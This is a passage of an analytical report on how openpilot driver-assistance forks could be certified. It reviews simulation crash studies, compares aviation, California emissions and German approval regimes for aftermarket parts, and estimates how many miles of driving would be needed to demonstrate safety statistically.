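Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, looked for the situations in which openpilot could follow another car without hitting it. They described each starting situation by three numbers: the gap between the cars, the speed of the car running openpilot and the speed of the car ahead. Their program began with a grid of such situations, simulated them, and struck out any that led to a collision. It stopped once *N* runs in a row had stayed within the situations that remained, where

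*N* ≥ ln *β* / ln(1 − *ε*).

A tester can then say, with confidence of at least 1 − *β*, that the chance of a run leaving the safe set is at most *ε*. For openpilot, the team used *β* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.1, which requires 66 clean runs in a row. This standard is fairly loose because it allows up to a 10% chance of failure per run. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 would require 688 clean runs.

When the lead car kept a steady speed, the program found a substantial set of safe situations, which grew as the gap between the cars increased. When the car ahead was stationary, openpilot avoided almost no collisions at speeds of 4.5 m/s (about 10 miles per hour) or more. Weng and colleagues point out that comma.ai does not design openpilot for emergency collision avoidance.

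The cap on braking can't explain that result, because a car braking at 3.5 m/s² from 10 miles per hour stops in about 3 metres, and the team tested gaps of up to 30 metres. So openpilot either failed to recognise the stationary car or failed to respond in time. The simulator may have contributed, because the neural network was processing computer graphics and the team had added the radar signals itself. The result is a good reason to test real cars, but it doesn't show how often they would crash.

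Openpilot was also inconsistent, sometimes stopping safely and sometimes crashing from the same starting situation. A certifier therefore couldn't rely on one successful run of each test, as they might when testing a seat belt.

In a more recent simulation, openpilot had similar trouble with a vehicle that stops. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, ran openpilot 0.9.7 through six situations, twenty times each, with the sensors working normally. The car was traveling at 50 miles per hour as it approached slower traffic. When the vehicle ahead suddenly braked from 30 miles per hour to a stop, openpilot crashed in 10 of the 20 runs, particularly on curves. It sounded a collision warning but had too little distance left to stop. The other five situations, which included another car cutting in, produced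 only 2 crashes in 100 runs.

*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) compares openpilot with a human driver in a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, in which a real car responds to a virtual environment. Openpilot generally kept to the centre of the lane at least as well as the human, but it left significantly less time before a collision in the stopping tests. These tests were generally much more dangerous with the real car than in pure simulation, which suggests that simulations like the ones above may make openpilot's braking look better than it is.

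None of these five studies tested a fork. Their results probably apply to a fork that keeps comma.ai's driving model and controls, but they provide very little evidence about one that replaces either.

### Braking from 80 miles per hour

Even when openpilot detects a stopped vehicle, the envelope limits how hard it can brake. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 80 miles per hour (35.8 metres per second), that is about 183 metres at openpilot's usual cap of 3.5 m/s² and about 80 metres at 8 m/s².

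Suppose openpilot first recognises a stopped police car 80 metres ahead. A car braking hard would just stop in time, but one limited to openpilot's braking cap would hit the police car at about 60 miles per hour. Raising the cap would help here but would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

The cap doesn't explain every crash, though. The Honda in the Missouri crash hit the vehicle ahead at slightly above its reported cruise-control setting, so if openpilot was controlling its speed, it had apparently hardly braked.

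### Whether the driver can cover the gap

Comma.ai replies that stopping for obstacles is the driver's job. The blog post says people must never rely on the car "to take or maintain an action". Stopping distances partly support this position. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react at 80 miles per hour travels 89 metres before touching the brake, then needs another 80 metres to stop, for a total of 169 metres. Openpilot would need more than that even if it braked at its cap without delay. An attentive driver can therefore stop in a shorter distance than openpilot could under its current limits.

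Chen and colleagues tested how well a driver and other protections work when openpilot misjudges the road. They gave the software false information about the distance to the vehicle ahead, the path it should steer, or both. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. They then added different combinations of a simulated driver with a 2.5-second reaction time, a copy of the panda's limits on commands, and automatic emergency braking. This table gives the share of accidents that some of these combinations prevented, based on about 120 runs per figure.

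| Protection | False distance | False steering path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking that uses the same false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The command limits added little to what the driver achieved alone, and the result was much worse with both faults at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that emergency braking can interfere by overriding the driver, but that can't explain the 38%, because those runs had no emergency braking. Chen and colleagues didn't test the limits by themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the limits are useless, but it gives no evidence that they prevent crashes of this kind.

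Emergency braking with a separate sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, because it could start braking when openpilot didn't. Comma.ai's envelope lacks this component, though many cars already have a version of it from the factory. Chen and colleagues note that some vehicles lose their emergency braking when a driver-assistance system is active. The developer of apilot says this also happens in one of its configurations, where the fork takes over speed control without a change to the factory wiring. An owner who installs such software could therefore lose the car's best protection in cases where the software may fail to detect a vehicle.

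Even when Chen and colleagues cut the simulated driver's reaction time to one second, the driver prevented only 78% of the accidents caused by a false steering path and 53% of those caused by a false distance. The simulated driver followed fixed rules and waited for a trigger, such as a warning or a gap of less than one car length. A good human driver would see brake lights well before that, so real prevention rates could be much higher.

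It could also be much lower, because the simulated driver was always awake. Alerts don't fully solve this problem. Rubaiyat and colleagues found that openpilot's alerts came on average between 2.7 and 6.1 seconds before the hazard, which is usually enough time. But openpilot gave no alert in 30.5% of the hazardous runs, so a driver who has learned to wait for the warning would be unprepared in those runs.

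Driver monitoring is meant to keep people out of that state, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Comma.ai reports that phone use while openpilot was engaged fell significantly on the same group of devices after it improved its phone-detection software. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison by the product's maker, and it measures phone use rather than crashes. A driver can also pass the camera's checks by facing the road while thinking about something else.

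The problem is worse for forks, because users find the monitoring annoying and developers are tempted to relax it. If someone weakens it, the panda's limits still keep the car from swerving violently, but the argument that doing nothing is safe no longer holds.

### What a tester could certify

A regulator could certify the panda's code. It is far smaller than the rest of openpilot, it doesn't learn, and its limits are numbers that a tester could check. There is precedent for approving one part of a larger system, since the FDA has cleared separate components of some medical systems. The certificate would have to name the car model, because the limits depend on it, and would cover any fork that left the code unchanged. It would show that the brake pedal always cancels openpilot and that the car won't change course faster than the stated limit, but not that the fork stops for a police car.

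A certificate that covered stopping would require driving tests of each fork. Such tests are feasible, since Weng and colleagues mapped the situations that openpilot handles safely at low speed with about 700 simulated runs of at most five seconds each, or about an hour of driving. However, a tester would have to add motorway speeds and stationary vehicles, check the simulator against real cars, and repeat the tests whenever a maintainer changed the driving model or the braking. The work would also grow with the number of car models that openpilot supports, and a fork's maintainer can publish a new version overnight.

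## How regulators approve aftermarket parts

Regulators routinely approve parts made without the original manufacturer's involvement. California also approves engine software written by outside companies, so its rules are the closest precedent for certifying a fork. The approval systems for American aircraft, Californian engines and German cars involve different tests but require similar information from applicants, and a fork's maintainers would struggle to supply some of it.

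### Aircraft parts

A company that wants to sell parts for another manufacturer's aircraft usually needs a parts manufacturer approval, which covers the part's design and production. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.303 Application* requires the applicant to name the product the part will fit and the factory that will make the part. The applicant must also submit drawings, test reports and computations, and specify the part's dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes.

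The FAA's *AC 21.303–4* (2014) covers two ways to prove that a part's design is sound. The applicant can show that the part is identical to one the FAA has already approved, or prove by test and computation that a different design meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant whose part is identical can rely on the earlier approval and does not have to repeat all the original tests.

This approach would suit the panda, the microcontroller that enforces openpilot's limits on steering and braking. If a regulator had certified the panda's code, a fork's maintainer could compare files to show that the fork uses the same code. A new driving model would need its own tests because it is intentionally different.

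Because a good design can still be badly made, the eCFR's Part 21 requires the approval holder to run a quality system that controls suppliers, inspects parts and deals with faulty ones that have already left the factory. The FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025), which guides the staff who evaluate manufacturers, now also refers to the agency's rules on safety management systems. Copying software doesn't wear out tools as manufacturing parts does, but a maintainer can still publish the wrong file.

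Owners can make parts for their own aircraft without this approval, an exception that already appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Replacement and modification parts* (2002). But the altered aircraft must still be airworthy. American car owners have more freedom, because federal safety rules don't stop them from modifying their own cars.

An applicant who wants to make a major change to an aircraft's design but doesn't hold the original type certificate needs a supplemental type certificate. FAA rules require the applicant to show that the altered aircraft, not just the new part, meets the applicable requirements. The supplemental certificate consists of the type certificate the FAA already issued and its approval of the change, so the applicant can build on the original finding without having the whole aircraft certified again.

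If the certificate holder allows someone else to use the certificate to alter an aircraft, it must give that person written permission. A certificated mechanic or repair station normally does the work, and an authorised person must approve the aircraft for return to service.

If an approved part turns out to be dangerous, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or remove it. The order applies to the aircraft's owners and operators, so it still works if the company that made the part has closed. NHTSA has no equivalent power to order drivers to remove a fork.

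### Engine software in California

An engine's computer controls fuel injection and spark timing, largely by looking up values in tables. Tuning companies sell altered tables, known as tunes or calibrations, that usually give the engine more power. The owner loads a tune through the car's diagnostic port, and a bad tune can make the exhaust much dirtier.

Section 27156 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits anyone from advertising, selling or installing a part that alters a vehicle's emissions controls unless the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, has exempted it by executive order. The federal government issues no matching certificate. Under federal law, the maker must support its own claim that a part does not worsen emissions, an arrangement that SEMA, the aftermarket industry's trade association, calls "essentially a self-certification responsibility".

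The current process, set out in CARB's exemption procedures for add-on parts, took effect in January 2022. For a tune, it works like this:

1. The company that controls the design applies. It lists the vehicles, describes what the tune changes, and signs a statement that the tune will not push emissions above the limits to which the vehicles were certified.
2. CARB chooses a "worst case" vehicle from the list. It considers which vehicle came closest to its emission limits when new and which the tune changes most.
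3. An independent laboratory tests that vehicle.
4. CARB reviews the results and may repeat the tests in its own laboratory.
5. If the tune passes, CARB issues an order that names the product and the vehicles it covers.

One application normally covers vehicles from a single carmaker that share the same class, engine layout, fuel, emission controls and emission standards.

The laboratory runs the car through a standard driving cycle and another with higher speeds and harder acceleration. Some cars also need a test with the air conditioning on. The laboratory must also check that the car's self-diagnosis system still works, because a tune that hides a broken catalytic converter could do damage for years.

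The applicant can pass by showing that the tuned car meets the emission standards for that model when new, after allowing for wear. Alternatively, the laboratory can measure the car's emissions in standard condition, install the tune and measure them again. In that case, no regulated pollutant may normally rise by more than 10%, though CARB can accept a larger rise if the car would still meet an existing standard for similar vehicles.

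### Letting users change the settings

A tune with adjustable settings is effectively many different products. CARB has the laboratory test the settings most likely to increase emissions, because if those pass, the milder ones should too.

The resulting orders vary in how much they let owners change. Under CARB's *Executive Order D-802-19* (2024), which covers tunes for General Motors V-8 engines, owners can enter a new tyre size or gear ratio but can't modify files that affect emissions. *Executive Order D-660-116* lets Mazda owners raise or lower the idle speed by 300 revolutions per minute and reduce the turbocharger's boost, but not increase it. A set of Volkswagen gearbox calibrations, covered by *Executive Order D-660-287*, has no user adjustments.

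Approval can therefore mean giving up features. In 2022, Cobb Tuning, the company behind the Mazda and Volkswagen products, told its dealers that it had changed its tuning software so that nobody could create files that a regulator might regard as bypassing emission controls (Wallens, 2022, *To meet CARB regs, Cobb drops some tuning features*). A certified fork would probably need similar locks on settings such as following distance.

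Worst-case testing works well for engines because changes such as more boost or a richer fuel mixture have fairly predictable effects, so engineers usually know which direction is worse. Testers could use the same approach for a software fork's following distance, but a retrained driving model has no setting they could test at its most dangerous value.

### What an order covers

In December 2025, CARB issued *Executive Order D-660-285* for a Cobb Tuning product that reprograms the engine computer of the Volkswagen GLI. The order covers model years 2019 to 2025 with one engine and names five calibrations, including separate ones for two grades of petrol. CARB found that the product does not reduce the effectiveness of the car's pollution controls.

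Cobb can't sell the product under another name or for another car without CARB's approval. Any change to the product that harms the emission controls invalidates the order. Cobb Tuning's *CARB EO numbers for COBB Honda Products* warns that only the listed part numbers are covered and that older or newer versions may not have an order.

The order is narrow. CARB forbids Cobb from advertising the product as approved by the agency, and states that the order does not certify any claim about environmental benefits. CARB also gives no opinion on whether the product complies with laws on safety equipment, even though the product lets the driver switch off traction control, which stops the wheels from spinning when they lose grip. Many cars leave the factory with a switch for this, so the feature may be harmless, but an emissions test can't show whether it is.

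### Checking the software on the road

California can check which software a car is running. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* explains how this works at Smog Check, the state's emissions inspection. The engine computer reports the name of its program and a verification number calculated from the program. If someone modifies the program, the number changes.

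Since 19 July 2021, cars have failed Smog Check if their software is neither the carmaker's nor covered by an executive order, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair. The inspector does not have to show that emissions have gone up (Autoblog, 2021). The owner must restore the original software or install an approved version before the car can pass.

This gives California a power over owners that NHTSA lacks. But petrol cars are generally exempt from the regular inspection for their first eight model years, so an illegal tune on a new car could go unnoticed for years. The verification number also comes from the computer that the tuner has reprogrammed, so a dishonest tuner might find a way to make it report the old number.

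CARB also requires companies that sell tunes to have a plan for collecting the identification number of each buyer's vehicle. If CARB asks for the numbers, the company has 45 business days to provide them. A similar list would make a fork much easier to recall.

After approval, CARB can buy and test up to five products from each manufacturer every year. It can also test cars on the road to find software that complies with the rules only during laboratory tests. If a product fails, CARB must revoke its exemption after giving the company ten days' notice and a hearing if requested. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Enforcement Action*, CARB can also order a company to stop an activity and submit a plan to correct the problem.

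### Germany's road permit

German law requires every car on the road to have an operating permit, which lapses after certain modifications. *Modification approvals in accordance with Section 19 (2) StVZO*, from the German inspection organisation GTÜ, lists the grounds: a risk to other road users, a change in the type of vehicle, or a possible increase in exhaust emissions or noise. The car then needs a new individual permit, according to *Tuning Ratgeber 2022* (2022), a guide from the safe-tuning campaign Tune It Safe.

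The permit does not lapse if the part has a suitable approval and the owner meets its conditions. Some approvals let the owner fit the part and drive without an inspection. Others require an inspector to check the modified car, and the driver may have to carry the papers.

Until recently, a parts maker could also rely on a report from a testing organisation, as long as an inspector checked each car immediately after installation. Germany's *Sechsundfünfzigste Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) ended that arrangement and introduced a national type approval for parts. Testing organisations could issue the old reports until 19 June 2025, and inspectors can accept them until 19 June 2028 (Tune It Safe, 2025).

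Parts makers now apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for part type approval, according to Qualität ist Mehrwert's *Teiletypgenehmigung ersetzt Teilegutachten*. A public authority therefore makes a finding that used to rest on a testing organisation's report. The testing company TÜV SÜD expects the change to help workshops because some parts will no longer need an inspection after fitting. Its article in Auto Service Praxis, *Aktuelle Änderungen StVZO* (2025), adds that power increases will still need one.

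German testers both measure and drive the modified car. The test rules for tuning parts in Krafthand (2026) include full acceleration, braking from high speed, hill starts and sudden load changes when the car is close to its limits. These tests are closer to what a steering change would need than anything in CARB's procedures. An approval can also extend to another carmaker's vehicles if they use the same engine and meet the remaining requirements.

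Changing a car's software also counts as a modification. An expert interviewed by Auto Service Praxis (2022) said that an unapproved power increase ends the permit, because the official guidelines treat power increases as a danger to road users. The 2024 regulation added that anyone changing the software of a car already in use must follow the official rules on such changes and the state of the art. Extensions that need no approval are exempt.

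Parts makers may need to drive a modified car on public roads to gather evidence for an approval. The same regulation now lets the car keep its permit during these trials if the company already holds an approval for vehicle parts or systems, or has passed the authority's initial assessment. A volunteer working alone would probably meet neither condition.

The draft *Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesrat, 2024) sets modest standard fines of €800 for a manufacturer or importer whose modification ends a car's permit and €400 for other businesses. Losing the right to drive the car is probably a stronger deterrent for its owner. If an approved part proves unsafe, the KBA can revoke its approval.

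### UN Regulation 156

Carmakers now change software after a car has been sold, so European authorities need to know whether the software in a car is still what they approved. To address this, UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to show that it has a working system for managing updates before it can get type approval, as KBA's *Cyber-Security & Software update* explains.

The regulation introduced an identification number for the software behind each approved function. Steering software, for example, has a number tied to the UN regulation on steering. The carmaker records which software versions each number covers. If a software change requires an extended or new approval, the carmaker must also change the number. An inspector can normally read the number through the diagnostic port.

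The regulation makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for the records. An outside company has no right to add its own program to them, so it would have to persuade the manufacturer to adopt its software. The manufacturer must also protect the numbers against unauthorised changes, which gives it a reason to block outsiders' access.

Neither this number nor California's would reveal openpilot. Because openpilot runs on its own device, the car's computers normally keep their original programs and still report the approved versions. A regulator that wanted to check for forks would need the comma device to report which software it was running, in a way the owner couldn't easily fake.

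### One steering change in each system

Suppose a small company writes software that lets a car's lane-centring system turn the wheel faster in tight bends. Version 1.0 fits one model of car.

The closest equivalent in an aircraft is a change to the autopilot. The company couldn't claim that its software was identical to the original, and the change would affect how the aircraft flies, so it would probably need a supplemental type certificate. The FAA would want to know what happens when the software fails as well as when it works. It accepts an industry standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, that requires more evidence when a failure would be more serious. For critical software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test that code. They could do this for a new steering limit, but not for a neural network that keeps a car in its lane, because no particular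 line of code carries out that requirement.

In California, the company probably wouldn't need an executive order, because software that only steers does not affect emissions. But a safety regulator could use CARB's before-and-after test. A laboratory would drive the standard car through a series of bends and measure how far it strayed from the centre of the lane and how hard the driver had to pull to override the steering. The laboratory would then install version 1.0, select the most aggressive settings and drive the same bends. The software would fail if any result was more than 10% worse.

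That test would catch a badly tuned controller, but it could easily miss a rare fault. Cars produce exhaust on every drive, so a few runs give a good estimate of emissions. Dangerous steering errors are much less frequent. If the factory software misjudged one bend in 10,000 and version 1.0 misjudged two, the risk would have doubled, but a test of 100 bends would probably find no errors in either. The test also assumes that the factory software is good enough to serve as a baseline, which no US regulator has certified.

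In Germany, an authority could well decide that faster steering puts other road users at risk, and the car's permit would then lapse unless the modification had an approval. The company could apply to KBA for one if the software counts as a technical unit that KBA can assess separately. Testers could work from the written limits in UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, including automated steering. Without a parts approval, an owner could take the car to an inspector and seek an individual permit. But an inspector who sees one car for an hour or two can learn little about how its software behaves in unusual conditions, and would have to rely on the company's test results.

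Suppose the company finds a bug and publishes version 1.1 a week later. The FAA would need to approve the new version if the change was major. CARB's orders name individual calibrations, so under its approach the company would normally need another order. KBA would have to decide whether it could extend the existing approval. In the meantime, a driver who installed the fix could be running unapproved software that was safer than the approved version.

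### What the approvals have in common

All three systems require a fixed product. The FAA identifies it by its drawings, and CARB by its calibration names and verification numbers. A digital fingerprint would identify a fork's release in the same way, but persuading maintainers not to change that release and drivers to keep using it would be harder.

The systems also need a named approval holder. Under CARB's rules on rebranded parts, one company can sell another's approved part under its own label, but the manufacturer that controls the design remains responsible for the emissions. A company could therefore apply on behalf of a volunteer project, but only if it had the final say over what went into each certified release.

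Every approval also lists the compatible products. This is a large burden for openpilot, which supports hundreds of car models. Grouping similar cars and testing the worst case would reduce the work. CARB can identify a likely worst case from official emissions results, but no comparable public figures show which cars are hardest for software to steer safely.

### Cost, data and delay

Testing is expensive for a small company and may be impossible for an unpaid volunteer. A California applicant has to find the test vehicles and pay an independent laboratory. CARB does not charge for repeating the tests itself, however, according to its *Manufacturers of Aftermarket Parts*. It can also add later model years to an order without new tests if the part and the car's emission controls have not changed in ways that matter. These savings help a company that can spread the remaining cost over its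 sales, but the developers of a free fork would still need another source of money.

Carmakers and aircraft makers also hold information that their competitors need. A company that wants to prove its aircraft part is identical to the original may not have the drawings, which often belong to the firm it hopes to undercut. It can use test and computation instead, but this usually costs more. CARB's before-and-after test largely avoids this problem because the laboratory can measure the standard car without seeing the carmaker's code.

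That solution works less well for steering. The carmaker may know that its stability system reacts badly to a certain pattern of steering commands, while an outsider would discover this only by happening to test that pattern. German-style driving tests would find some of these interactions. A regulator could find more by requiring carmakers to disclose the limits of their steering and braking systems to applicants, though carmakers would object that this could help hackers.

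Approval is also slow by the standards of software. If CARB decides to repeat a laboratory's tests, its procedures allow 10 business days to give notice, 30 to do the tests once it has the car, and 15 to report the results. Together these steps can take 11 weeks, not counting the original tests or delivery of the car. This delay can prevent a bad update from reaching thousands of drivers overnight, but it also leaves drivers with a known bug while the regulator checks the fix.

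CARB has a quicker procedure for products whose design, fit and function stay the same, but a bug fix would not normally qualify because it changes how the software works. For some medical software, the FDA can approve future changes in advance through a change-control plan, which lists the changes and the tests each must pass.

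## What accident and fleet statistics show

If approval works, approved modifications should do about as well in service as the original product, and unapproved ones should often do worse. American aviation records broadly fit that pattern, although the evidence on approved parts is more expert judgement than published failure counts. The figures for openpilot are too sparse to show whether it is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving, and a small fork would need decades to drive enough miles to find out.

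### Approved aircraft parts

In 2007 the FAA set up a team to examine its rules for replacement parts, repairs and alterations by companies that don't hold the original certificate. Aircraft and engine makers had complained that these companies didn't have to meet the same standards they did. The team disagreed, writing in its draft report that there is "no difference" in airworthiness between original and aftermarket parts (quoted in Thurber, 2008, *FAA Study Critiques OEM Views on Aftermarket*).

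The team's reason was that both kinds of part must meet the same airworthiness standards. That shows the rules are equally strict, but not that the parts fail equally often. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Report on Rules and Policies for Repairs, Alterations* (2008), the team reviewed regulations, policy and practice for critical engine parts and met companies and industry groups. The notice mentions no accident data. In *FAA PMA Overview*, the FAA's Lucas (2019) told a workshop for parts makers that the team also concluded that business competition, "not safety", was a major driver of the dispute.

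*Applying Best Practices to Military Commercial-Derivative Aircraft Engine Sustainment* (Chenoweth, Boito et al., 2016) cites a 2009 FAA report that found approved parts to be as reliable as the originals. All major American airlines use such parts extensively, according to *Engine Sustainment Study* (Brandt, Dalton et al., 2020). One supplier had sold airlines more than 43,000 turbine blades by 2010, and a blade failure can wreck an engine. If these blades failed much more often than the originals, airlines would probably have noticed and would have had good reason to stop buying them.

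But FAA approval may not fully explain the parts' good safety record. Chenoweth and colleagues found that the big airlines employ their own engineers to evaluate parts before using them. Many smaller airlines and leasing companies ban the parts, partly because they can't monitor them and partly because the parts lower an engine's resale value. According to Lucas, almost 75% of approvals use a design licensed from its owner or rest on a supplemental type certificate, so only about a quarter are for parts that a company copied or redesigned on its own.

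More records wouldn't necessarily show how modified products compare with unmodified ones. FAA researchers studying repairs and alterations to airliners examined more than 440,000 reports of mechanical problems and learned little from them, because most mechanics had filled in only the comments fields. A regulator that wants to make the comparison has to require reports to state whether the product was modified.

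### Home-built aircraft

Americans may also fly amateur-built aircraft, under much looser rules. The FAA doesn't approve the design. An inspector looks at the finished aircraft once and reviews the builder's paperwork. The builder then flies it away from populated areas, usually for at least 25 or 40 hours depending on the engine and propeller. After that, the builder signs the logbook to say that testing is complete, and doesn't have to show the FAA the results.

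The accident record of home-built aircraft shows what can happen when amateurs certify most of their own work on a machine that can kill them. These aircraft aren't strictly modifications, since most builders assemble a whole aircraft from a commercial kit.

Experimental amateur-built aircraft have a poor safety record. NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) found that they made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners, and flew about 4% of its hours. In 2011 they had about 15% of the fleet's accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. Between 2001 and 2010, their fatal accident rate per hour averaged about four times that of similar aircraft.

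The NTSB compared the two groups' accidents over those ten years:

| | Home-built | Similar aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents classed as engine failure | 23.2% | 14.0% |
| Accidents classed as loss of control in flight | 23.1% | 13.7% |
| Accident aircraft that had flown under 10 hours | 9% | 0.3% |
| Accident pilots' median flying time, all aircraft | 1,000 hours | 810 hours |
| Accident pilots' median flying time, this type | 61 hours | 152 hours |

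Structural failures were uncommon, so poor construction doesn't seem to be the main problem. The pilots had flown slightly more overall than those in the comparison group, but had less than half as much time in the type of aircraft they crashed.

Buyers of used home-built aircraft had similar trouble. They owned more than half of the home-built aircraft that crashed in 2011, but only 23.5% of the owners and builders in a survey that year had bought theirs used. Fourteen accidents happened on a new owner's first flight, compared with ten on the first flight of a newly built aircraft. Many buyers had no proper flight manual, because nobody had checked that the builder wrote one. A driver who installs a stranger's fork is in much the same position as these buyers. An update can also change how the car behaves after the driver has got used to it.

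These figures can't show how many of the deaths full certification would have prevented. The NTSB compared home-built aircraft with a group of mostly single-engine aircraft on personal and business flights, but the two groups still differed in design and use. The flying hours also come from a survey. Even so, a fourfold difference is large, and it is based on more than 2,000 home-built aircraft in accidents over ten years, which is far more data than exists for any fork.

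The NTSB sent twelve recommendations to the FAA and four to the Experimental Aircraft Association, the main body for amateur builders. It wanted builders to test that the fuel system works and document the result, and it wanted the FAA to review the flight-test records and the resulting manual before allowing normal flying. It also recommended better training for pilots who move to an unfamiliar aircraft. It did not ask for full type certification. A regulator could treat forks the same way by testing the function that fails most often and checking the maintainer's records, which would take far less work than examining the whole program.

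Fatal accidents in home-built aircraft fell by 30% between the 2012 and 2013 fiscal years, according to AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* (2013). The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) credited the aviation community's safety efforts, including its own. That may be right, but with so few fatal accidents (54 in 2011), a 30% fall in one year could be largely luck.

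### Diesel pickups without emission controls

A regulator could ban unapproved modifications because of their risks. The Clean Air Act does this for emission controls, and unlike the federal rule on disabling safety equipment, it covers private owners. In 2020 the maximum penalty for tampering with a vehicle was $4,819 for an individual and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that, despite the ban, owners and workshops removed the emission controls from 557,478 large diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15% of the trucks in that class from model year 2003 or later.

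The agency got this number from sales records. An owner who removes the controls almost always needs a "delete tune", software that lets the engine run without them and keeps the warning light off. Sellers normally lock each tune to one truck, so the EPA counted one truck per sale. It had sales figures for 352,109 trucks, or 9% of the newer fleet. It estimated the rest by assuming that the distributors whose records it held accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales.

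Those percentages are rough guesses, so the total could be too high. It could also be too low, because the EPA left out twelve product lines for which it had no data, as well as trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. The EPA warned that the figure did not measure how common tampering was nationally. According to an EPA (2023) podcast, "no one really knows" the national rate, which could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

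The estimate is good evidence that a ban doesn't stop people from modifying vehicles when they have a strong reason to. Removing the controls saves on maintenance and can give the truck more power. But nobody knows how many owners would have removed them if that had been legal, so the figures don't show that the ban was useless.

The EPA concentrates on the companies that make and sell the devices. In the few years before late 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices, and it made the problem a national enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. This approach would work less well against forks, because volunteers who give software away have no sales to stop.

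The pollution was easier to estimate than the harm from a fork would be, because a tampered truck pollutes whenever it runs. The EPA used laboratory tests where it could. In those tests, trucks without emissions controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as trucks with them. The EPA multiplied the extra pollution per mile by the miles the trucks would probably still drive, and estimated a total of more than 570,000 tons.

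### Openpilot's 414.6 million miles

Comparing the death rate with Comma.ai's devices to the American average proves very little. Comma.ai reports that drivers have covered about 414.6 million miles with its devices, and NHTSA cites three deaths in its investigation. These figures give a rate of 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with an American average of a little over one.

The first problem is that the published total includes miles driven without openpilot engaged. If openpilot was engaged for half of the total, the rate would be about 1.4 deaths per 100 million engaged miles, above the average.

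People also tend to use driver assistance on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The national average also includes old cars, drunk drivers and motorcyclists. A fair comparison would be with similar drivers in the same models of car on the same roads, using only the factory systems.

The death count may also be too low. Comma.ai can report only the crashes it learns about, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order dates from 2021, while the mileage total appears to go back to the company's early years.

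Forks distort both the death count and the mileage. The Louisiana crash, which accounts for two of the three deaths, reportedly involved a fork called FrogPilot. Excluding that crash would leave one death, but the miles driven on forks would also have to be excluded, and comma.ai's total doesn't separate them. Some of those miles may already be missing from the total, because comma.ai bans devices running certain forks from its servers.

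Even with perfect records, there would be too few crashes to estimate openpilot's fatal crash rate precisely. The three deaths happened in two crashes, and it is better to count crashes than deaths because deaths in the same car aren't separate evidence about the software. Two fatal crashes in 414.6 million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Openpilot could therefore be much safer than average driving or more dangerous.

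Research on other companies' systems doesn't supply the missing evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, research comparing Level 2 and Level 3 systems with human drivers has had mixed results.

### How many miles a fork would need

Suppose a regulator wanted to show from road deaths alone that a fork was no worse than a chosen benchmark. If cars running the fork have *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rm*). To rule out a rate as high as *r* with 95% confidence, the regulator needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

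*m* ≥ ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

To show that it meets a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average in the early 2010s, the fork would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 1,000 cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, 23 years, even if the fork was always engaged. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, or 36 years.

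The test would also reject most good forks. A fork twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

The roughly 30,000 cars with comma devices could cover the distance in about nine months if they all ran the same software, but they don't, and each new version restarts the count. A full restart is a little too strict for small changes. If a maintainer only translated the menus, a regulator could reasonably keep counting the old miles. But somebody would have to show that the change didn't affect the driving, and that requires engineering judgement, not just mileage. If the driving model were replaced, most of the old miles would no longer count.

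### Evidence that arrives sooner

Regulators can get an answer sooner by counting crashes of any severity, which are far more common than deaths. Suppose the benchmark was 200 crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the rate American police record. A thousand cars driving a total of 12 million miles a year would average 24 crashes at that rate. If cars running the fork had 15 or fewer, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that the fork was no worse than the benchmark. A fork that was twice as safe as the benchmark would pass this test about five times out of six, and the test would take one year instead of 23.

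A low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. A fork might prevent many scrapes by keeping the car in its lane but still drive it into a stopped police car at motorway speed. The regulator would therefore need to look at the types of crash as well as the total number. It would also need better data, since companies don't have to report a Level 2 crash to NHTSA if it only damages the cars.

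Devices could record even more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or a driver suddenly taking over. These would help a maintainer spot a bad update within days, but they are harder to interpret than crashes. The number of takeovers depends partly on how cautious the driver is, and a low number could mean either that the system is driving well or that the driver has fallen asleep.

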